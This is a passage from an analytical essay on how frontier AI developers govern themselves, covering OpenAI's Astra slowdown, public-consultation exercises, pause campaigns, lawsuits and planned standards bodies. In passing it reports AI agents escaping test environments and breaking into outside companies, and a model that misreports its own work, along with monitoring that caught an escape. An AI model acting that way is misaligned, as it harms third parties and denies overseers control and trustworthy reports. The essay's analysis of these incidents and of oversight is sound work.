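It is uncertain whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt. The company paused only the Astra work that fell short of the new controls and let the rest continue. That is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But the 2025 document details security controls only for High models, and OpenAI did not explain in August when it had settled the stricter ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, judged that OpenAI's steps followed the framework's rules.

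### Constraint or damage control

The case that the framework constrained OpenAI rests mainly on Astra. The company ran its own tests, applied a definition it had written earlier and announced an unwelcome result before outsiders could discover it. It then delayed a flagship product and its largest training run. The release came only 27 days after the announcement, but even a short wait was a real sacrifice, as was Anthropic's six-week delay that November.

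Critics can reply that OpenAI acted only after Hugging Face had exposed it. Constantin counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in the three weeks before the slowdown. OpenAI resolved an ambiguity in its own favour in February, before any public disaster, but resolved its doubts about Astra against itself in August. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the intrusion, but its own account lists the intrusion first of the two developments that made the work more urgent.

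The intrusion explains the stronger isolation and wider monitoring better than the old framework does, because that framework had not led OpenAI to adopt them in time. The framework better explains Astra's rating, since the tests and the definition already existed and Astra's results were much stronger than Sol's. Public scrutiny probably made a lenient rating riskier for OpenAI, but without the framework, critics would have had no published standard to hold the company to.

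The costs are also smaller than they look, because a reputation for dangerous ability has commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw cyber defence sales as a crucial source of revenue and was offering Astra's strongest abilities to selected partners. A Critical rating restricts who can use the model, but security firms can also infer from it that the model is exceptionally capable. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, since few customers want a product that misreports its own work.

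### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and strengthen security throughout development. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law, and it supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

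In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed building a national framework on state safety laws, so the request was not a complete reversal prompted by the intrusion. Calvin mocked the company's account of its past support but welcomed its admission that a model can be dangerous before release.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suspected that the new duties could protect OpenAI from competition. Monitoring requires staff, software and computing power, which established firms can afford more easily than start-ups. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI made this argument against state rules in 2025. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

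The suspicion is weaker if the new duties, like the duty to publish a framework, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Small start-ups would then be exempt, and the duties would fall on large rivals that, like OpenAI, can afford them. The suspicion would be more serious if legislators lowered the revenue threshold. In either case, OpenAI would gain if rivals had to pay for monitoring that it had already installed.

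The proposal would also leave OpenAI with most of its discretion. It targets the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company, but would not make OpenAI's promise to halt development legally binding or let an outsider decide when a model is Critical. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further and called for a national law with mandatory standards and a way to pause development. California's legislative session was in its final days when OpenAI made its request, and it was unclear whether legislators had time to act.

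### What changed, and who was reassured

OpenAI addressed part of the conflict by changing how it trains and tests models. The monitoring caught the September escape, which is better evidence of change than a new policy document would be. But OpenAI did not give its critics any new power to enforce the framework. It still rates its own models, decides whether their safeguards are sufficient, and rewrites the rules. The attorneys general may be able to punish harm under ordinary law, and California can enforce the narrower document, but neither can block a dangerous training run.

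The intrusion damaged OpenAI's standing with the 15 attorneys general, who accused it of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe. Safety campaigners became more suspicious of its ratings, although some welcomed its request for regulation. OpenAI's safety researchers viewed the slowdown more favorably, and one of them, Boaz Barak, said he was proud of the company's caution. There is little direct evidence of what ordinary customers thought.

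As OpenAI's models became more powerful, more people also had reason to object. When the models were weaker, a failed internal test mostly affected OpenAI itself, but by 2026 it could harm companies that had never agreed to OpenAI's framework. In Beetham's terms, this makes it harder to justify letting OpenAI alone rate its models.

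## Developers' attempts to give the public a say

OpenAI and Anthropic have both conceded that a developer should not decide alone how its models behave. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate such decisions, and Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had an outsized role in choosing its models' values. Both companies then began asking outsiders what the rules should be.

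### A thousand Americans draft rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 the company and an outside group, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write another.

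*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Screening questions excluded people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in trial runs had been confused. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.

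The Collective Intelligence Project cut the list to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as well as proposals that a constitution could not carry out, such as making the AI report illegal activity. Polis then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95 per cent of a group of 800 people support a statement, but only 30 per cent of a group of 200 do. Overall, 82 per cent agree, but the score is 0.285. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, so a large group could not outvote a small one. They chose that cut-off to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they feared training might fail on a very different text.

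Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in the company's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Statements that ranked the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, were left out because the two groups of participants disagreed about them.

Anthropic trained a small research model on each constitution. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution was slightly less biased on all nine social dimensions tested. The experiment may understate the difference, because both models learned from the same prompts, and some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

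The company had not promised to adopt anything. It never released the public's model, but it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Each trial needed at least 500 participants. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding", and that finding better methods mattered more than the answers. The suggested questions all concerned how models should behave, such as when an assistant should give medical advice.

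OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 grant applicants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more likely to approve of how models behaved. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, had trouble transcribing discussions because the software handled local languages poorly.

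One team produced guidelines that each won over 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

The grants gave OpenAI methods for consulting people but no rules it had to follow. OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for using public input.

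A separate pilot was more relevant to the disputes over dangerous models. In June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project had the American public rank the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the ranking would inform the criteria for releasing models. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework still left release decisions to the company's leaders.

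### From rankings to rules

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, all without reading the Model Spec.

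An AI model then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches participants' views. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers regardless of the Model Spec's rules.

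OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, partly with the help of another model. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less likely to change a rule the more fundamental it was. The company did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

A second set of results from the same study, published in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), contains about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. The researchers supplied some and participants wrote others. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to exclude religious commentary and another is to include Islamic context.

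To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers. When one of two answers scored higher on the criteria, participants preferred it a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This result is modest, but no single score can match everyone's preferences when people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They propose using the criteria to study disagreement and diagnose how models behave, and OpenAI has not committed to following them.

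In 2026, Anthropic held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). The participants made no decisions, but Anthropic hoped that the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution and the company's tests of the model.

### How much power changed hands

A company can consult thousands of people and still make every decision itself. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) therefore proposes the Democracy Levels, modelled on the scale used for self-driving cars. The levels grade how much of a decision a company has handed to a democratic process, meaning one in which participants are equals at an essential stage.

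| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| L1 | Informs the decision | When to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer |
| L2 | Writes a rule that takes effect by default | A power to amend or veto, under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding rule | The choice of when to ask |
| L4 | Makes binding rules, and starts automatically in stated circumstances, such as before a model's release | The design of the system |
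| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Nothing within that field |

Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its level on the scale, for instance by how representative and well informed the participants are. Meta's programs show why the two need separate grades. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual social media posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Its Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but reach only L1. Two of the paper's contributors work at Meta.

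Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1, with some hesitation. The other grades below apply their definitions.

| Exercise | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | L1 | One principle reached a released model, and Anthropic chose which |
| Democratic Inputs grants | L0 | OpenAI was testing methods, and no decision depended on the results |
| Collective alignment | L1 | Participants' rankings led to changes in the Model Spec, but OpenAI wrote and approved them |
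| CoVal | L0 so far | OpenAI published the criteria without tying a decision to them |
| Anthropic's 2026 dialogues | L0 | The company chose whom to invite, and they did not represent a public |

Anthropic could have reached L2 in 2023 by announcing beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it might reject them. L3 would have required it to promise to adopt the result.

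Ovadya and colleagues accept that a higher level is not always better, because a company could bind itself to a badly made decision. OpenAI had a similar worry in 2025, because its participants ranked answers to particular prompts without necessarily considering wider dangers, such as the use of a permissive rule to manipulate voters on a mass scale. This is a good argument against L3 but a weaker one against L2, under which OpenAI could still have vetoed a dangerous rule for reasons it had published in advance.

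Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has serious effects on people who cannot easily avoid them. Their examples include the safety tests a model must pass before release. Apart from the 2023 ranking of risks, the developers' exercises dealt with how a chatbot should answer. Users can partly adjust those answers, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that a model carried out would have had no such control.

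### The constitution Anthropic wrote

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with an 84-page document, *Claude's Constitution*, which names Amanda Askell as the main author and Joe Carlsmith as the author of significant parts. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models while writing it, and published it partly so that people could comment. This is L0 on the Democracy Levels because no democratic process was involved. Anthropic was not obliged to carry over the principle it had taken from the public.

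In *The Code Is Not the Law*, an essay for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) credit Anthropic with unusual openness but argue that it claims too much by calling its document a "constitution". They say the document has constitutional style without constitutional legitimacy. In a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the laws, and a constitution protects the governed from their rulers. Anthropic does all three jobs itself, and a hospital that has built its work around Claude has no constitutional remedy if the company rewrites the document.

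They also point out that the document does not cover every customer. A spokesperson said models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. This was not a breach, because Anthropic had said from the start that the document was for its general-access models, but the limited scope restricts what "final authority" can mean.

Anthropic says no existing term was perfect. It chose "constitution" because such a document creates something and gives it a purpose, and because the word also means a person's basic nature. It compares the document to a trellis that supports a plant as it grows. This only partly answers the criticism, because the document, like a legal constitution, also overrides any conflicting instruction or guideline. That supremacy applies to Claude's training and gives the public no rights against the company.

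Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself at Yale Law School, accepted that the word "constitution" can mislead and said that little should depend on it (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). He is probably right that a new name would change little, since OpenAI has just as much control over its more modestly titled Model Spec. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues suggest a more substantive change, in which Anthropic would cite international human rights law. Critics could then judge the document by a standard the company did not write.

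Carlsmith sees a different use for publishing Claude's constitution. If Anthropic rewrote it to make Claude obey the company's chief executive in everything, people would notice and could protest. He admits that this safeguard is limited, because Anthropic does not publish all its training data and methods, and because a protest might achieve nothing.

### Consultation as a way to learn

The developers' best reply is that consultation can improve a model even if nobody has to obey the result. In Anthropic's 2026 discussions, scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, although Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder helped or just the pause to consult it.

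The grant teams' findings also support the reply, since one survey is a poor basis for a permanent rule if opinions shift from day to day. OpenAI described its grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. Carlsmith goes further, arguing that elected legislatures express the public's will better than a focus group can, though he adds that American democracy alone cannot represent the rest of the world.

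This defence works only if a company claims only to have learned something, and OpenAI has claimed more. It called greater legitimacy a "key goal" of its 2025 study, while admitting that such an automated procedure might not provide enough of it. Elsewhere OpenAI describes collective alignment as one of the ways to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, although people who can only advise have no control.

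Selznick distinguished between sharing power and sharing only responsibility. The participants gained no power in this sense, and hardly any responsibility, because their role ended when they submitted their answers. The farmers in Selznick's study, by contrast, went on helping to run the programme. There is no public record of either company adopting a change that its own reviewers opposed, which would be the clearest sign of influence.

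### What the public gained

The exercises led Anthropic to adopt a principle on disability and OpenAI to amend the Model Spec. But they did not give anyone outside the companies a way to enforce the revised rules or to stop a company from reversing them. People who objected that a private firm had no right to decide such matters alone could still object on the same grounds.

It is hard to say whether the consultations improved anyone's opinion of the developers. Two of the grant teams found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI, but that is different from confidence in OpenAI. Ovadya and colleagues welcome the early exercises as imperfect first steps, whereas Klaassen and Schroeder do not think that Anthropic's openness about its constitution has earned the company the authority that the document's title implies. Opinion polls about AI companies would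 not settle the question, because few respondents are likely to have heard of these efforts.

OpenAI alone decided when to consult ChatGPT's users, even as their number grew to hundreds of millions. This is a greater weakness than the number of participants, since a well-chosen sample of 1,000 can represent a very large population.

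## Opponents who want development stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public how a chatbot should answer, but not whether they should build more powerful ones. A safety framework sets out the conditions under which a company will continue developing AI, so it cannot satisfy people who want the company to stop or who believe it had no right to start.

### From an open letter to a hunger strike

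In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. Neither happened, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Amodei saw little sense in slowing down at the time because he thought models were too weak to act coherently on their own or do much damage.

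In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company end its pursuit of AI that surpasses people. Two other men held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, Michael Trazzi, asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would halt if every other major developer agreed to do the same. Neither company agreed to the protesters' demands.

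The Superintelligence Statement, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, followed in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The call for public buy-in is a demand for what Scharpf called input legitimacy, which a company could not meet by making its models safer.

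Some opponents have worked out how a halt might operate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications alone. Because the two governments do not trust each other, much of the proposal covers how to verify compliance without relying on developers' promises.

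### A data centre in Indianapolis

Local campaigners have blocked construction without settling any of these arguments. In 2025 Google asked Indianapolis to rezone 468 acres in Franklin Township, much of it farmland, for a data centre campus costing more than $1 billion. Residents objected that it would use too much water and electricity and could raise their bills. On 22 September, Google's lawyer withdrew the application minutes before a vote by the city-county council, which had seemed likely to reject it.

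The residents succeeded because Google needed permission from people they elected. Their victory addressed the local dispute, but Google could still build elsewhere, and the council had no say over what Google trained in its other data centres. If many towns refused, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the opposition to data centres as grassroots and bipartisan.

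Other protesters feared that soaring AI valuations could end in an economic crash. On 9 November 2026, a group of them blocked an employee entrance at Anthropic's Manhattan offices. Police arrested five of them, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, and the protest did not stop Anthropic from going public.

### What the polls asked

Campaigners often claim that the public is on their side. Polls show public support for regulation, but support for a halt depends more on what the pollster asks.

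| Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, for itself | 5,410 American adults, August 2024, published in April 2025 | How much confidence people have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults, spring 2025 | Whether to keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% speed |
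| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

The institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was proved safe. A developer could agree with the second group in principle and keep working towards that proof. The institute also campaigns for a ban, whereas Gallup's sponsor exists to strengthen America's position in technological competition, so Gallup's finding is harder to dismiss as a campaigner's result. But Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed, and someone who prefers rules may still want development to continue.

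Public support for the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter varied with the wording of the poll. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent of Americans in favour, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

In Pew's survey, 62 per cent also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so we can't reliably infer from people's distrust of companies whom they would prefer to put in charge. All these polls predate the intrusion into Hugging Face and the public alarm of September 2026, so they may understate current concern.

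### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

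No law bans building powerful AI, so the plaintiffs rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can use it to stop a practice that conflicts with other laws or public policy. The complaint cites three policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. The nuisance claim covers both past incidents and possible future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The plaintiffs also invoke a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

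To sue under section 17200, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible.

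Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Musk's warning that AI could destroy civilisation. It also cites Anthropic's stock market filing of 10 November, in which the company said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies must warn investors about risks, and the plaintiffs are using those warnings to argue that no responsible business would continue.

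The requested order is harder to defend than the evidence. A policy of promoting safe development implies that some development will continue, and California's legislature chose in Senate Bill 53 to regulate large developers without banning their work. A judge would also have to decide what counts as "more capable". The order would freeze each company at its own level, which would preserve the leaders' advantage over Meta, and developers outside the case could continue. But an order covering the leading American companies together would leave fewer rivals to take over the work than a pause by one company alone.

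OpenAI has argued that courts should not make such decisions. When a Hawaii resident sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company met safety standards it had publicly endorsed, it replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument has some democratic merit, but at the time Congress had passed no law addressing the plaintiff's complaint.

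State governments have made narrower demands. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending when the nonprofits sued. In October, eight other states sought an order to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values. In response to Florida, OpenAI said that it had already paused training its most capable models and that any policy should apply to the whole industry.

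### A pause if everyone else pauses

By mid-2026 developers were making some of the statements the hunger strikers had wanted from them. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Hassabis had said he would support a pause too. All of them made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

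Hassabis's statement was close to what Trazzi had demanded outside his office, though there is no evidence that the hunger strike caused it. The statement also carried little risk, since a company can safely promise to stop in circumstances it does not expect. The conditions are reasonable if pausing alone would only hand work to less careful rivals. But the statement set no trigger, so nobody could tell whether it was time to negotiate.

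In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
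- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. According to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026), Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

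The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Amodei as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, had objected to an earlier Amodei essay, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment.

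Even a slowdown faces legal and political obstacles. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing* identified this as a central problem for several schemes, including one in which a shared auditor tests every developer's models and all developers pause if one model fails. Amodei accepted that some coordination would need government support. Trump rejected the slowdown, and China called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

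AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a precise rule as one option: companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. An evaluator could check when training finished far more easily than whether a developer had taken "adequate time".

### Where a self-regulator gets its power

Hassabis had proposed a different outside check in July 2026, a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The industry would fund it and the government would oversee it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms.

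FINRA is a private nonprofit that brokerage firms fund. It writes rules for them, inspects their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to it. A firm that resigned to avoid a fine would lose its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm can appeal the commission's decision to a federal court.

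The Trump administration considered a similar regulator for AI that summer, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

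On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems were fixed.

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms selling securities to the public, by law | Companies that choose to join | Six companies that chose to sign |
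| Government's role | Approves most rules and reviews penalties | None planned | Meets the companies to discuss progress |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Not yet set out | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, but a company that misses one faces no penalty.

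The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would go further by creating licensed organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, citing an incident at Anthropic. After a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. Anthropic discovered this months later, only by searching old records, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

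OpenAI backs the bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Rubio-Licht's (2026) *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour unless someone requires the company to fix what they find.

### Outside control or a club of insiders

Some evidence supports the view that these proposals are a step towards outside control. The companies planning the standards body first wanted federal oversight, which the administration failed to provide. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief asked for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. The White House accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

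Critics think the companies are protecting their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Gomez also has a commercial interest, but his question about who writes the rules is fair. If legislators copy the accord into law, the companies' own controls could become the legal measure of safety, much as Edelman found with employers' anti-discrimination procedures.

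The companies' requests for binding rules count in their favour, but they have not yet had to follow the rules they asked for. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes legislation more likely. If a bill lets an outsider block a release, the companies' lobbying over its details will be better evidence of what they want than their essays.

### What the objectors have obtained

Developers have mostly kept this conflict under control. Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI temporarily halted some of its training, but each company decided when to resume. Evaluators with employee-level access may discover more than outsiders could before, but they still cannot order anyone to stop. Of these objectors, the residents of Franklin Township came closest to getting what they wanted, through a council that had the power to refuse.

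Rivals cautiously praised the calls for a slowdown, but people who want binding limits were not satisfied. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded international rules instead of voluntary standards. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, called the warnings irresponsible, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares.

As the developers have grown more powerful, their leaders have come to agree with campaigners that AI could be catastrophic and is advancing too fast. In Beetham's terms, that shared belief weakens the justification for leaving the decision to the developers. The plaintiffs in San Francisco are now asking a judge to act on that belief.
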